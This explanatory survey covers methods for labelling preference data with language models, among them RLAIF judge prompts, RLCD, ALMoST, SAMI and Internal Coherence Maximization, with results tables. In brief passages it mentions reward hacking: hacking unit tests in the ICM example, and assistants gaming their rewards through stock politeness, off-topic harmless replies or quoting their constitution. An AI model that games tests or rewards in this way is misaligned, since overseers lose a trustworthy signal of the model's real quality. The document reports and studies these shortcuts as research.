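The most thorough tests of judging prompts come from Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which used AI labels to train models on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The judges were all PaLM 2 models that Google had instruction-tuned without reinforcement learning. The results therefore show how prompts and size affect a judge that already follows instructions, rather than a base model.

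The prompt had the usual parts and ended with "Preferred Response=" or similar words. The software read the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", and averaged over both orders. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched human labels:

| Prompt for PaLM 2 L | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, one example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
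| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Examples helped the judge only on harmlessness. To check that they hadn't just picked a bad example, Lee and colleagues tried ten different one-example prompts for summaries, but the best only matched the prompt with no examples. They suggest that the judge could already handle summaries and helpfulness, so the examples were only a distraction. For harmlessness, the judge had to pick the *more harmful* response, the reverse of the usual question, and the answers to the two examples were 2 and 1. The examples may have helped by making this reversal clear.

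Written reasoning gave the best results for summaries and helpfulness, but only in prompts without examples. A base model can't easily use such prompts because it needs examples to show it the format. Adding examples of reasoning to the detailed prompt lowered agreement on all three tasks.

Lee and colleagues also tried averaging over several chains of reasoning, which Bai and colleagues had avoided by clamping the labels. With 16 chains per pair, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and it fell further the more randomly they sampled. Clamping takes less compute than averaging, and it may also have been the better choice.

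The judge's 78% is slightly above the 73 to 77% rate at which human annotators agree with one another on this dataset. The comparison favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the annotators had been highly confident.

The size of the judge made a larger difference than the prompt:

| Judge (summaries) | Agreement with people | Chose the same position in both orders | Position it then favoured |
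|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% |

A judge that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders for half of all pairs, split evenly between the first and the second. When PaLM 2 XS picked the same position twice, it almost always picked the second, which shows a strong bias rather than just noise. Dropping the pairs where its two judgments disagreed would have removed more than half of its data. The bias could come from the position or from the number "2", since Lee and colleagues did not test them separately.

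Despite these faults, the labels from PaLM 2 XS were useful. Lee and colleagues used them to train a summariser of the same size, which had already learned from human-written summaries. People preferred its summaries to those it wrote before reinforcement learning 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large judge supplied the labels. Correcting for summary length brought both figures to 59%.

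One reason may be that the preference model smooths out the judge's errors. The one trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS agreed with 66.4% of held-out human preferences, compared with 62.7% for the judge itself, although the judge had the easier test. Averaging over both orders removes most of the judge's position bias. Some of the remaining error is random and tends to cancel over thousands of pairs, but a preference model can't correct errors that the judge makes consistently.

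Training on the large judge's labels worked about as well as training on human labels. People preferred the RLAIF summariser to the supervised one in 71% of comparisons, and the RLHF summariser to the supervised one in 73%. They had no preference between the RLAIF and RLHF summarisers. In the harmless dialogue task, people rated 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF responses.

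In the one comparison Lee and colleagues made, the prompt with higher agreement also produced a better summariser. People preferred the summariser trained with the 78.0% prompt to the one trained with the 76.1% prompt 59% of the time. But the preference model from the 78.0% prompt was less accurate on held-out human labels, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Neither agreement nor preference model accuracy is a safe substitute for checking the finished model.

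### Scoring without a preference model

Lee and colleagues also tried doing without pairs. During reinforcement learning, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS rated each new response from 1 to 10. The software read the probability of every number and computed the weighted average

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gave 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the score would be 6.7. The software then rescaled this score to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

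People preferred this summariser to the one trained on pairwise labels from a same-size model 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length. The prompt contains only one response, so order bias can't arise. The judge also scores the model's latest responses, whereas a preference model is trained on old ones. However, this method requires a call to the judge for every response during training.

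In helpful dialogue, the judge and the model in training started from the same checkpoint, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The model improved by training on its own judgments, but it had already been instruction-tuned. A base model would have to use a ten-point scale consistently, which is harder than picking one of two letters.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Base models appear to have an advantage as judges because their confidence matches their accuracy more closely than post-trained models' confidence does. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI measured GPT-4 on part of MMLU and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. This is calibration in the statistical sense, whereas the "N/A" correction only removes a bias toward particular answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know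 What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) likewise found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, while an RLHF model was overconfident.

Good calibration should make a base model's soft labels more informative, but the advantage is modest. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the RLHF model with a single temperature $T$, which turns a probability $p$ into

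$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

They used a temperature of $T = 2.5$, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. A developer with a few hundred labelled pairs could use them to set a temperature for an instruction-tuned judge too.

The MMLU questions also have right answers, while people often disagree about which response is better. A model can be calibrated on chemistry questions and still overrate a confident, badly reasoned answer. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging over the two answer orders flattens the probabilities markedly, so even a well-calibrated judge may end up underconfident. It is safest to check the calibration of the averaged labels against some human verdicts on similar pairs.

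### Tests with base models as judges

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly this procedure to measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, in base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They gave each model two examples, read the probabilities of A and B, and averaged over both orders. They calculated self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate a panel of three stronger models gives the same responses. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

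When the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B compared their responses, the base model overrated its own by 25.6 percentage points and the instruction-tuned version by 0.2. When the 8B and 70B base models judged each other's responses, the 8B model overrated its own by 21.6 points and the 70B model by 0.4.

Chen and colleagues read this as stronger self-preference in small models, but inaccurate judging could produce much of it. If the panel gives the small model a win rate of 25%, a judge that guesses at random would give it 50%, an excess of 25 points without any favouritism. Style also contributes. When the comparison was repeated after another model had rewritten all the responses in a more attractive style, the 8B model's excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

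Either explanation counts against using small base models as judges, although self-preference matters less when one model writes both responses. It could still skew the verdict if one response is a revision that reads less like the model's usual text. The 70B result is more encouraging, but it covers only the overall win rate, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out.

Instruction tuning doesn't eliminate order bias. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, and each changed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

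In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a base model with 12 billion parameters and its instruction-tuned version scored texts by 24 written criteria. The base model's scores varied from text to text, but they failed the study's validity check in all three tasks, which included peer review and upvotes for stories. The instruction-tuned model passed. The paper concludes that base models of this size cannot judge texts by a rubric. This is evidence against using a base model of that size for direct scoring, but it doesn't settle whether such a model can choose between two responses, which is an easier task.

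Fine-tuning on labelled pairs can also turn a small base model into a judge. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b to output "A" or "B" and averaged its preferences over both orders of the answers, which gave 68.8% accuracy. It then used a temperature of 0.2 to make the preferences more decided, which turns a probability of 0.60 into 0.88. In a strict pipeline, the base model would have to supply the training labels itself.

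The evidence so far favours using a large base model and asking it to compare the two answers in both orders. With a model of 8 or 12 billion parameters, a developer should check a few hundred of its verdicts against human choices before generating a whole dataset. In SALMON, even a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model did little better than chance at judging harmlessness.

### A constitution needs a judge to mean anything

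If the criterion is a constitution, the judge also has to interpret it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this interpretation matters, using the method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). In that method, a model proposes principles that would explain an existing set of preferences, and a judge then tries to reproduce the preferences from those principles.

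Principles can conflict, so comparing two responses also requires a way to turn the principles into a verdict, which Clifford and colleagues call the executor. Suppose a constitution favours accuracy, politeness and brevity, and one response is more accurate and more polite than the other but much longer. The longer response wins under a majority vote of the principles but loses under a rule that puts brevity first. If the executor is a language model with the whole list in its prompt, nobody has written down how the principles are weighed.

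Clifford and colleagues compared executors, the methods that apply a list of principles to choose between two answers, on three preference datasets with six instruction-tuned models. Given the same principles, the language model and a majority vote over the separate principles agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. The language model matched 64.5% of the human choices, and the vote matched 60.7%. The researchers attribute part of the language model's lead to its own background preferences, which fill the gaps in a vague list. One of the judging prompts in *Inverse Constitutional AI* relies on these preferences, while another tries to discourage their use.

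The difference narrowed when the researchers made the principles clearer by removing weak ones early and rewriting mediocre ones using counterexamples. Agreement between the two executors rose to 78.4%. The vote then reproduced 64.6% of human choices, and the language model reproduced 65.5%.

The models also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured in 72 to 73% of cases. One model's repeated runs agreed in about 80% of cases, so some of the disagreement between models is noise, but some comes from interpreting the same words differently.

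Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution should be evaluated together with the model and the rule that apply it. They didn't test base models, but their conclusion should apply to them at least as strongly, because a base model's verdict also depends on the worked examples. Drawing one principle at random for each pair, as Bai and colleagues did, is closer to taking a vote among the principles than to weighing them all together. Putting all 16 principles into one prompt is therefore a different experiment, even with the same constitution and base model.

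This also suggests a quick test before training. A developer can relabel a sample of pairs using a second set of examples, a second base model or a vote over single principles, and look at the pairs whose labels change. Clifford and colleagues recommend sending those pairs to people, who can then revise the principle that caused the disagreement.

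## Preference pairs without asking the model to choose

Small base models judge badly partly because the usual pipeline gives them hard pairs to compare. It samples both responses from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from LLaMA-7B. A user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to accuse them of something terrible. One response suggests doing it in a tweet, and the other suggests a vaguer accusation. Neither is clearly better, but LLaMA-7B, as the judge, preferred the second with a probability of 0.58. About 60% of its judgments were even closer to 0.5.

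Researchers have found several ways to label preference pairs without asking the model which response is better. Most of these methods generate the two responses under different conditions, chosen so that one response is probably better, and label that response as preferred.

### RLCD: a good prompt and a bad prompt

In reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), Yang and colleagues make two copies of each prompt, which is a conversation ending with "Assistant:". They change the ending to "Assistant (harmless, helpful response):" in one copy and "Assistant (harmful, unhelpful response):" in the other. The base model continues both, and the response to the first copy is labeled as preferred, regardless of its content. To sharpen the contrast, they give the assistant's earlier turns in each copy the opposite description from its final turn.

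For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions, modelled on Anthropic's 16 principles for judging, and drew one pair at random each time. For helpfulness, they used a single pair. For a third task, outlining a story from a premise, they varied the opening of the reply, for example by promising "interesting twists and turns" or "a very generic outline". The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the desired trait and as little as possible otherwise, because any other difference also affects the label.

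The prompts were about 40,000 conversations each for harmlessness and helpfulness, taken from Anthropic's public data, and 40,000 story premises. The base model LLaMA-7B wrote the pairs in one set-up, and LLaMA-30B wrote them in the other. In both, the preference model and the final assistant started from LLaMA-7B.

Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with two alternatives that used the same base models. Their RLAIF version sampled two responses from the plain prompt and had the base model judge them in Anthropic's multiple-choice format, without worked examples. Their version of context distillation fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the responses to the positive prompts and ignored the negative ones. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 pairs of responses from the finished models. The table shows how often it preferred RLCD:

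| Pairs written by | RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Untrained LLaMA-7B | 82.8% | 90.7% | 76.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Untrained LLaMA-7B | 78.9% | 81.3% | 55.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |

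Human raters scored 200 pairs for each comparison on a scale where the two models' scores add up to 9. They agreed that RLCD was much better than RLAIF at 7B, with 5.62 against 3.38 for harmlessness. But they saw no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and context distillation at 7B (4.51 against 4.49). At 30B, they rated RLCD and RLAIF as equally helpful and slightly preferred RLCD's outlines, while GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. RLCD therefore has a large advantage over RLAIF with a 7B judge, but a small one, if any, with a 30B judge.

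### Where the advantage comes from

To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD pairs but had the base model relabel them, then trained a second assistant on the new labels. When the base model was LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the original labels in 86 to 89% of comparisons on the three tasks. With LLaMA-30B, GPT-4 preferred that assistant in 55% of comparisons for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and 36% for outlines. LLaMA-7B is evidently much better at writing a good and a bad response than at telling them apart, while LLaMA-30B can do both.

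When RLAIF used the positive prompt for both responses, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81 to 90% of comparisons, so the contrast between the prompts matters more than the positive prompt itself. Replacing the judge's soft labels with hard ones did not bring RLAIF level with RLCD either.

The researchers also measured how often each kind of label agreed with a preference model trained on human labels:

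| Source of the label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B as judge | 44% | 56% |
| RLCD prompts, LLaMA-7B | 54% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B as judge | 46% | 66% |
| RLCD prompts, LLaMA-30B | 60% | 74% |

RLCD's labels are better in every case, but 54% is barely above chance. The judges did worse than chance on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one.

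A simple model from the paper's appendix helps to interpret these figures. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge misreads each response by a random error of the same size. The judge then picks the better of two samples from the same prompt 75% of the time, but only 53% of the time when their quality differs by 0.2 or less. With RLCD, the accuracy depends on the gap $g$ between the average quality of responses to the two prompts:

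$$P(\text{label is right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 3 gives 98% accuracy overall and 57% on the close pairs. A gap of about 0.95 is enough to match the judge's 75%.

The measured accuracies correspond to much smaller gaps. For LLaMA-7B, 68% accuracy on helpfulness corresponds to a gap of 0.66, and 54% on harmlessness to a gap of only 0.14. The true gaps are probably larger, because the preference model used to measure accuracy also makes mistakes. Still, the descriptions seem to have shifted the responses only modestly, and RLCD won because the real judges were far worse than the idealised one.

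The main comparison also handicaps the judge, whose prompt had no worked examples. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues added Anthropic's examples to the judging prompt for harmlessness. These are the accuracies of the resulting preference models on human-labelled pairs:

| Source of the training labels | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without examples | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Judge with examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |
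| RLCD | 52.4% | 55.9% |

With examples, the 30B judge did slightly better than RLCD on this measure. GPT-4 also found the assistant trained with this judge more harmless than RLCD's in 58% of comparisons, but less helpful in 57%. The assistant had partly collapsed into a stock reply. It told a user who wanted bolt cutters for a burglary that it was "not sure" how to help, and gave almost the same answer to someone who had just flown to Atlanta. The researchers suspect this happened because all the worked examples were about harm. At 7B, the judge still did poorly even with examples, and GPT-4 found RLCD's assistant more harmless in 80% of comparisons.

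### ALMoST: bigger models and better prompts

RLCD asks for a bad response. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead get one from a weaker model or prompt. They assume that a response is better if it comes from a larger base model, or from a prompt with more or better examples. Their assistant, ALMoST, was built at the South Korean company NAVER.

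They used five set-ups, ranked in advance, and LLaMA-30B with a new prompt came first. Its three handwritten conversations have longer, better-formatted answers than the HHH prompt. To test the ranking, GPT-4 compared each set-up with Alpaca-7B on 80 questions, in both orders:

| Assumed rank | Base model | Examples in the prompt | Wins out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3, new prompt | 77 |
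| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5, HHH prompt | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3, HHH prompt | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3, HHH prompt | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1, HHH prompt | 12 |

The order is right on average, but the last two set-ups are equally weak, so a label that ranks one above the other is close to random. The quality of the examples mattered most. LLaMA-7B with the new prompt won 52 times, more than LLaMA-30B with the HHH prompt.

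LLaMA wrote 10,000 requests from ten seeds using the Self-Instruct method, and each set-up answered them. Even a good set-up sometimes produces a bad response, so Kim and colleagues filtered the pairs twice. The first filter removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know". It also required the supposed winner to be longer than the loser or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ is the mean response length and $S$ is the standard deviation. For example, if the mean is 400 characters and the standard deviation is 200, a winner of 300 characters or fewer can stay only if it is longer than the loser.

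For the second filter, they trained a preference model on 20,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, then kept only those of their own pairs on which it agreed with the ranking, about 13,000 in all. The pipeline therefore relies partly on human data, because people wrote and voted on the Stack Exchange answers.

A preference model trained on these pairs agreed with 65.2% of Anthropic's human labels for helpfulness. Training on about 11,700 of the human labels, all from single-turn conversations, gave the same accuracy, and training on all 43,835 gave 71.8%. Training on the Stack Exchange pairs alone gave 63.7%, so the synthetic pairs were only slightly better than existing public data.

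The preference model then selected training data for the assistant. LLaMA-30B with the new prompt generated four responses to each request, and the highest-scoring one went into a set of about 20,000 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these demonstrations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Replacing the HHH prompt with the new one raised the fine-tuned model's win rate against Alpaca-7B from 15% to 40%, as judged by GPT-4, and selecting the best of four responses raised it to 54%.

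Human raters preferred the final assistant to Alpaca in 55% of comparisons. Against Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, it won 25% of comparisons and tied 25%. Reinforcement learning raised its helpfulness and truthfulness scores but lowered its scores on MMLU and Lambada, an alignment tax like the one Askell and colleagues had looked for.

### SAMI: matching responses to constitutions

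Neither of these methods teaches a model to read a constitution. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, train for this directly. Their method, SAMI, has a base model answer each request under several constitutions, then trains it so that each response fits its own constitution better than the others. For $N$ constitutions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and a request $x$, let $y_j$ be the response that the model wrote under $c_j$. Training maximises

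$$O = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response. The first fraction keeps the constitution fixed and compares the responses. The second keeps the response fixed and compares the constitutions. Together they estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and responses, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

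Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the model answers under two constitutions. The log-probabilities here are invented:

| | Response 1: suggests a locksmith | Response 2: explains the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution 1: helpful and harmless | −40 | −39 |
| Constitution 2: helpful, not harmless | −43 | −38 |

The matching pairs are on the diagonal. In the first row, response 2 is more likely than response 1, so response 1 gets a share of only $1/(1+e^{1}) = 0.27$. In the second row, the matching response gets 0.99. In the columns, the matching constitutions get 0.95 and 0.73. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these four shares, which is 0.42, and most of it comes from the first row. Training therefore mainly makes the locksmith response more likely, and the lock-picking instructions less likely, under the first constitution.

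The base model must already connect constitutions with behaviour to some extent. It does in the example, because each constitution makes its own response relatively more likely. SAMI strengthens this connection without treating either response as better. The user still has to put the desired constitution in the prompt, so SAMI produces a model that follows constitutions better rather than an assistant with fixed values.

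Fränken and colleagues trained in three rounds, each starting again from the base model but using responses from the previous round's model. The last round took only six gradient steps, on 768 examples. For dialogue training, they used the principles "helpful" and "harmless" and an opposite for each, which made four constitutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the constitutions, and the researchers shortened them.

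GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed the helpful and harmless constitution. After correction for length, the trained mistral-7b beat its base version in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness requests and 77% on harmlessness requests. It beat the official instruction-tuned version, mistral-7b-instruct, in 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness. Each test had 250 requests, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the 54% result is hardly distinguishable from a tie.

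For summaries of Reddit posts, the principles asked for brevity and completeness. The researchers also trained mixtral-8x7b, a larger model from the same company, and compared two authors for the principles. The win rates were:

| Base model | Author of the principles | Against its own base version | Against mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | mistral-7b-instruct | 71% | 47% |
| mistral-7b | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
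| mixtral-8x7b | mistral-7b-instruct | 63% | 65% |
| mixtral-8x7b | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

It made little difference who wrote the principles, so a person could presumably write them and keep the pipeline strict. The mixtral results in the last column are less impressive than they look because the larger model already did slightly better than mistral-7b-instruct before any training.

A third experiment trained Llama 3 70B on 15 varied principles, such as summarising like a pirate, and tested it on five others. With written reasoning, the trained model beat its base version in 68% of comparisons on the principles it was trained on and 67% on the new ones. This suggests that it learned to follow principles in general, at least for summaries.

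### Votes, edits and a user's next words

Preference labels can also come from existing human behaviour. In preference model pre-training, Askell and colleagues first train the preference model on millions of public pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs come from edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The model then needs fewer purpose-made labels. With 500 purpose-made pairs, the pre-training clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones.

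Removing the ranking from the public data worked better than keeping it. For each pair in which A ranked above B, the researchers made two new pairs, in which "GOOD: A" beats "BAD: A" and "BAD: B" beats "GOOD: B". This raised accuracy by about 5 points with 500 purpose-made pairs, and by 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on the original ranking must later unlearn it, because a new task may rank the same texts differently. Kim and colleagues used only 20,000 Stack Exchange pairs because they saw no benefit from large-scale pre-training of this kind in their preliminary tests.

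*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) uses a reaction that no user has actually given. The researchers wrote 10 positive and 10 negative replies for each of three aspects of helpfulness, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!". A language model then estimates how likely each reply would be after a response. For one aspect, with positive replies $F^+$ and negative replies $F^-$, the score is

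$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+}\log p(f \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-}\log p(f \mid x,y)$$

and the final score averages the three aspects. Suppose the average log-probability is −8 for praise and −11 for complaints after one response, and −7 and −8 after another. The first response wins by 3 to 1, although praise is likelier after the second. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method agreed with 66.4% of labels on average across eight sets of preference pairs. Using only praise gave 54.7%, and using only complaints gave 57.5%.

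Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.7% to 33.2% after DPO training on its own responses, labelled this way. Qwen2-7B-Instruct did not improve on that test. Both models are instruction-tuned, so the method's value for a base model is unproven. In principle it would suit a base model well, because predicting a user's next message is ordinary text continuation.

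### Rewards for length, politeness and echoes of the prompt

When the label comes from how a response was made, the preference model can learn any difference between the two groups of responses, including ones unrelated to quality. In early RLCD runs, some descriptions mentioned politeness, and the assistant learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Yang and colleagues removed many of these mentions. When they used descriptions that concerned only harm, the assistant often gave harmless replies unrelated to the conversation. GPT-4 still rated it more harmless than the alternatives in 69 to 81% of comparisons, so a test of harmlessness alone would not reveal the problem.

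The wording of the prompt can also reverse the intended contrast. In one RLCD pair, a user asks how to vandalise a mailbox. Under the negative prompt, LLaMA-30B scolded the user for "unethical, immoral, illegal desires", apparently repeating words from that prompt. Under the positive prompt, it said it could help in many ways but couldn't give specific advice. RLCD labels the scolding as the worse response, although it is arguably safer.

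RLCD also made the model's responses longer. On helpfulness requests, the 7B version averaged 118 tokens, compared with 79 for the untrained model and 34 for context distillation. When a user asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model answered "The light bulb," while the RLCD model wrote a long paragraph that wrongly credited him with the video camera. Yang and colleagues point out that more detail often makes an answer more helpful, but they did not correct their win rates for length, so some of RLCD's large advantage at 7B may come from length alone.

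As a baseline, Kim and colleagues always chose the longer response, which agreed with 59.4% of the human labels for helpfulness. Without the filter for length and stock phrases, their preference model reached only 55.5%, so the assumption about model size and prompts did worse than length alone. With both that filter and the Stack Exchange filter, the model reached 65.2%, which means it had learned something beyond length. Dropping only the Stack Exchange filter gave 63.3%.

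A model trained with SAMI can also take a shortcut by quoting its constitution, which makes the response easy to match to that constitution. Under the constitution, responses should be "detailed and insightful", and the trained mistral-7b introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", although the base model's recipe was much the same. When asked for an actor's email address, the trained model replied that this was outside the scope of "my constitution". Training for too long made the model produce gibberish, so Fränken and colleagues kept the number of steps low.

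SAMI's dialogue responses also became longer, but here the researchers corrected for length. They split the comparisons by whether the trained model's response was longer, calculated a win rate for each group and averaged the two. For example, if the trained model writes the longer response in 80% of comparisons and wins 75% of those but only 45% of the others, its raw win rate is 69% and its corrected rate is 60%.

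Pairing human-written text with model-written text can create a shortcut. Askell and colleagues replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with model-written text. This improved transfer to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, in which models wrote all the wrong answers. Results were mixed on ethics tests that contained no model-written text. The preference model had probably learned in part to recognise model-written text, which would help little in a strict pipeline, where a model writes both responses.

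## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels chosen because they predict one another

A judge that sees one pair at a time may apply a different standard to each. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also relies on a base model's judgment, but it labels a whole dataset together and searches for labels that predict one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and used a variant of it to train an assistant at Anthropic without human preference labels.

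### The score

ICM turns every task into true-or-false claims. For preference data, each item contains a request, two responses and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. The item ends with "I think this Claim is", and the base model continues with "True" or "False". The opposite claim, that B is better than A, is a separate item.

Suppose a dataset $D$ contains items $x_i$ with provisional labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

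$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the base model's probability. For each term, the software puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt as worked examples, adds $x_i$ at the end and reads the probability of $y_i$. The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can recognise, because it can then work out a missing label from the rest.

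Labelling every claim "True" is also an easy rule to recognise. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

$$I(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, and neither can two different answers to one mathematics problem. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

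where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability and normally starts at 50.

### Four claims about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing without solving the problem. Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. The example comes without probabilities, so those in this table are invented:

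| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first set scores higher than the next two because honesty and correct code go together in the model's concept of harmlessness. But the last set scores highest, even though it contains two contradictions. Each contradiction subtracts only 2 points, even after being counted twice because the sum covers both orders. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions in the labels, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

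The second set also follows a coherent rule, with the answers reversed. ICM can reject it only if its labels predict one another less well under the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related score that handles this better. It multiplies the probability of the first label alone by that of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a model gives claims 2 and 4 a probability of 0.9 of being both true and 0.1 of being both false. Each label then predicts the other perfectly, so $P(D)$ is 0 for either choice, but the joint probability favours "both true" by nine to one.

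### The search

With 2,000 claims there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM builds one up by a method inspired by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Pick eight items at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that could contradict a labelled one, such as its opposite claim, get about 100 times the usual weight in the draw.
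3. Give the item the label that the base model finds likelier with the other labelled items in its prompt.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two items and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it changes $U$ by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, and otherwise undo it. Return to step 2.

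The temperature $T$ at step $n$ is $10/(1 + 0.99 \log n)$, with a floor of 0.01. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points at step 1, and a 2% chance at step 1,000. A larger $\alpha$ magnifies every loss of predictability, so Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

The repair comes before the decision in step 5 so that a correct new label can overturn an old mistake. Starting with a few random labels is a compromise. When the researchers started with labels for the whole dataset, whether random or guessed by the model, the search often got stuck in a poor solution. With no examples, the model had too little context to understand the task.

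Once the search ends, the labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning the same base model.

### Results with Llama 3.1

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks: checking solutions to GSM8K problems, checking answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choosing the better of two responses to requests from the Alpaca dataset. Each training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 items. The table gives accuracy on held-out items after training on different labels:

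| Task | Base model | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

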